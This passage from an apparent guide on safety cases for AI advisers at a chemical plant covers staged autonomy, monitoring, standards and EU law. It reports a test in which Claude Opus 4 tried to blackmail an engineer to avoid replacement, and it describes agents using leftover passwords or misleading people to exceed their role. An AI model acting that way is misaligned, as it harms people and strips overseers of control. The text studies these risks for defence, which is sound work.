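Next, the assistant runs beside the existing alarm system for several months without showing operators its output. This reveals problems that tests on past data can miss. For example, during a burst of 200 alarms in ten minutes, the assistant may take 90 seconds to make a recommendation when operators have only 60 seconds to decide. The company should not show operators the advice if it regularly arrives too late, if errors are clearly more common than in the tests, or if a dangerous recommendation remains unexplained.

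Before deployment, a system can be run silently, meaning that it produces advice but operators do not see it. Six months of this without a problem is weak evidence about how the system handles cooling failures, because a plant that has five a year would expect only two or three in that time. Silent running also cannot show how operators will act once they see the advice.

If the results are good, the company can increase the assistant's authority in stages:

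1. The assistant displays the relevant procedure and readings.
2. It recommends a response.
3. It prepares the command, and the operator confirms it with a click.
4. It starts the standby cooling pump without approval.

Each stage needs its own evidence, even if the model stays the same. At stage 2, an operator has to find the pump on the screen and may notice that it is the wrong one. At stage 3, the operator no longer has to find the pump and so loses that chance to catch the error. The company should return to stage 2 if operators in the simulator confirm more wrong commands than they would have carried out themselves. Before stage 4, engineers have to show that starting the pump is safe whenever the assistant can do it, or install a conventional device that prevents the pump from starting when it would be unsafe.

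Monitoring then has to detect whether conditions or behaviour have changed. Operators who reject only 1% of recommendations may have a very good assistant, or they may have stopped checking it. Regular simulator sessions that include some wrong advice can show which is true. Serious accidents are too rare to serve as a warning, so the company should also track emergency shutdowns, unfamiliar inputs and errors that operators caught in time. It should decide beforehand what increase in these would lead it to withdraw the assistant, and give someone on every shift the power to turn it off. If operators can no longer run the plant safely without it, that is also a reason to withdraw it until they have practised.

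A new version of the model needs fresh approval. Suppose it gives unacceptable advice on 20 of the 2,000 test alarms instead of 29, but 12 of those 20 are alarms that the old version handled well. The error rate has fallen, but operators who have learned when to distrust the old version will meet errors they don't expect. The company should keep the old version if the new one makes new errors on dangerous alarms, and repeat the simulator test if the errors occur on different alarms. Changes to the model's instructions, the procedures it reads or the sensors can also change which alarms it gets wrong. If the supplier can change the model without the plant's agreement, the evidence may suddenly stop applying, so the company should refuse that arrangement from the start.

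### Showing that an adviser remains an adviser

Many language models now work as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps and using other software. An alarm agent might search maintenance records, query a database and send messages. The company then needs evidence that the agent gives good advice and that it does nothing beyond advising.

A company deploying an AI agent can't assume that it will behave well. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), a safety report on two of its language models, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company. When the model read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, it often tried to blackmail the engineer. The testers had deliberately left it few other options, and newer models have since replaced it, so the result is weak evidence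 of how often a current agent would exceed its role in a chemical plant. But it shows that a model given an assistant's job can go far beyond it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument that a plant could adapt. An inability argument is that the system can't do the harmful thing. In the resin plant, for example, a one-way connection could carry readings out of the control system and nothing back. A control argument is that the assistant can send commands, but separate software blocks unauthorised ones. A trustworthiness argument is that the assistant could send harmful commands but won't.

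The inability argument is the strongest for an adviser because engineers can inspect its cables and permissions, while the trustworthiness argument is the weakest because it rests mostly on watching the agent behave well. By the rule of three, showing that violations are very rare would take thousands of independent trials without a violation, and those trials would have to include the incentives to misbehave that the agent will face in use.

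Testers can deliberately tempt an agent to exceed its authority. In a test, the reactor might keep heating up while nobody answers the agent's messages, a maintenance note might say that the agent has emergency permission to open a valve, or a shared file might contain a password. Testers should count the agent's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measures that could contribute to a functional safety analysis of an agent: how often it takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. ADMITBench adds a sound rule that a model's authority can shrink during an emergency but can't grow because the model claims to need more.

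An agent that cannot operate the valves itself can still exceed its role by getting people to act for it. It might email a contractor asking them to disconnect an alarm, or present a suggestion as an order from the shift manager. The tests should therefore cover every message the agent can send. If the agent tries even once to use the leftover password, or to command equipment by any other route, the company should close that route and test the agent again before deploying it.

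### What AMLAS and the technical standards require

AMLAS, which comes from the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. It has six stages:

1. Define what the rest of the system needs from the model to be safe.
2. Turn those needs into requirements that a tester can measure.
3. Collect data and justify why they are suitable.
4. Train the model.
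5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Install it and test it as part of the whole system.

The second stage is often the hardest. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car has to recognise people near a crossing from 50 metres away. This becomes a requirement that the model's box around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person.

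Each stage produces evidence and a section of the argument, and a failure at one stage can send developers back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole method to an emergency brake for pedestrians and reports that the method calls for 34 items of evidence. That is a lot of work for one component, though any serious project would need to do much of it anyway.

AMLAS leaves the people responsible for the whole system to decide how much risk is acceptable. It also assumes that the safety needs in the first stage are correct, which a separate safety case has to justify. It focuses mainly on models that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error. The resin plant can use the stages on requirements, verification and installation for a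 general language model from another company, but it has little evidence for the stages on training data and learning.

International standards focus on equipment, but *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that one of them, IEC 61508, can also apply to decision-support tools whose wrong results may affect safety. The main published guide for AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which classifies systems by how they use AI and by what kind of AI they contain.

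TR 5469 defines six usage levels, from A1 to D. At A1, the AI is part of the safety system and makes decisions automatically. At D, the AI is outside the safety function and engineers have separated it well enough that it cannot affect that function. Using AI only to develop a safety function counts as less critical than running it inside one. TR 5469 also sorts AI into the three technology classes found in the draft of IEC 61508, based on how adequate existing methods are for developing and reviewing it.

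In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) apply the scheme to an AI adviser they designed for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. Ordinary sensors measure the hydrogen in the air now, whereas the adviser forecasts where a leak will spread and estimates how certain that forecast is. A separate conventional system shuts down the fuelling if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The researchers assign the adviser to level D because that shutdown works whatever the AI predicts.

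This is a good design, and level D means that the adviser can't disable the shutdown. But a safety case also has to address whether operators make better decisions with the forecast, and whether a falsely reassuring one could lead them to wait until the shutdown has to act. Level D doesn't establish either. The researchers tested the forecasts on data from an experimental channel because they knew of no open data from inside a ship.

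KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by two German workplace safety researchers, criticised a draft of TR 5469 because its usage levels ignored how dangerous the application was and its classes depended on whether existing standards could cover the AI, rather than on features of the technology. The published report still classifies AI by its potential to comply with existing standards. As a technical report, it offers information but sets no requirements. It also provides no methods for AI that designers use to make equipment inherently safer, or for AI used in information for users.

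Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements. In May 2024, ISO and IEC dropped an initial single-document project, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, and the work now has three parts. Part 1 will contain the requirements, for use with the relevant functional safety standards. Part 2, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, will give guidance, including on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 will contain examples. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development. The resin company can use the drafts as a checklist, but it can't yet claim compliance with a finished specification.

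### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include certain AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, and AI for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Annex III does not list chemical production, so the resin assistant's status would depend mainly on whether it counts as a safety component of a regulated product.

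The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic event logging. It must give users clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also assess whether the system complies before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. The organisation using the system must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

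Article 14 deals with human oversight. The system must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what it can and cannot do
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI programming agent, matches these abilities to software features and working practices. It addresses automation bias with labels that mark the strength of the evidence, including one for unverified claims. Such labels may well help, though the annotations in the Ohio State experiment did not protect people from wrong predictions. People can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it, and Article 14 requires only awareness. The simulator test with wrong advice is therefore stricter than the law's wording, and the company should use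 it even if the assistant turns out not to be high-risk.

The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that the law delayed them by 16 months for the Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The delay gives standards bodies more time to finish documents such as TS 22440, but it also lets suppliers sell some systems for another year or more before the duties apply.

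### Can a safety case justify anything?

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, and their company has often already spent a great deal on it, so they may collect evidence in its favour and explain away the rest. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

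*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for better safety cases, accepts that confirmation bias is a concern when people build a case to support a system. Competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but companies usually bring them in occasionally and mostly near the end, when changes are expensive. Under the proposal, teams search for defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) throughout the work and record them in the safety case. They can also write a counter-case to argue that the system is unsafe.

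*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For the resin plant, this could be a simulator session in which operators followed wrong advice and lost control of the reactor. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, the operators knew they were in a test, so they may have checked the advice more carefully than they would at four in the morning. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording each doubt, including its source and the parts of the argument it affects.

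Outside reviewers can find many problems even in a safety argument that a capable company has written about its own system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims. The reviewers divided the argument between two people, who then criticised each other's work. The flaws they found included an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters (reasons the argument might fail). These flaws don't show that the model was dangerous.

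Reviewers can only advise, however, and a company can record their doubts and deploy anyway. The best protection is to write down, before anyone sees the data, which results would stop deployment, and to let someone outside the project enforce those limits. In the resin plant, the project manager could easily argue after the test that a 36% upper limit was just bad luck with a small sample. If the company had already set the maximum at 10%, the manager would have to argue openly for changing it.

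### When waiting also does harm

Gathering this evidence takes time, and people may be harmed while they wait. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the AI tool. Requiring near-perfect evidence before using the tool there would have protected patients from its mistakes, but they would still have been exposed to the clinicians' errors.

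A rough calculation shows when it makes sense to use a system during further testing. Suppose it prevents b serious errors a year if it works and causes h a year if it doesn't, and p is the probability that it doesn't. On average, using it is better than waiting if

p < b / (b + h)

The worse the existing service is, the more uncertainty people can reasonably accept about an AI system. A poor service that could avoid eight serious errors a year by using the system, but risks causing four, should deploy it unless the chance of harm is above 67%. A good service that could avoid only one error and risks the same four should deploy it only if the chance is below 20%.

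The formula also supports caution. If a failure could release toxic gas over a town, h is so large that even a small p is too much. The two numbers are also connected, because an understaffed service has the most to gain from AI but the fewest people to catch its errors. The fair comparison for an AI system is the best improvement the service could afford, which may be a second operator on the night shift.

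Early use should also produce the missing evidence. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, so patients began to benefit while researchers measured the effect. If all the clinicians had received it at once, a later improvement could have had many other causes. The resin company could similarly pick random shifts on which operators see the assistant's advice about faulty sensors. The assistant's error rate on those was 1%, and most mistakes would lead only to an unnecessary inspection. The company would need better evidence before showing operators advice about cooling failures, and it would need to check that operators on the chosen shifts did not start to expect that advice too.
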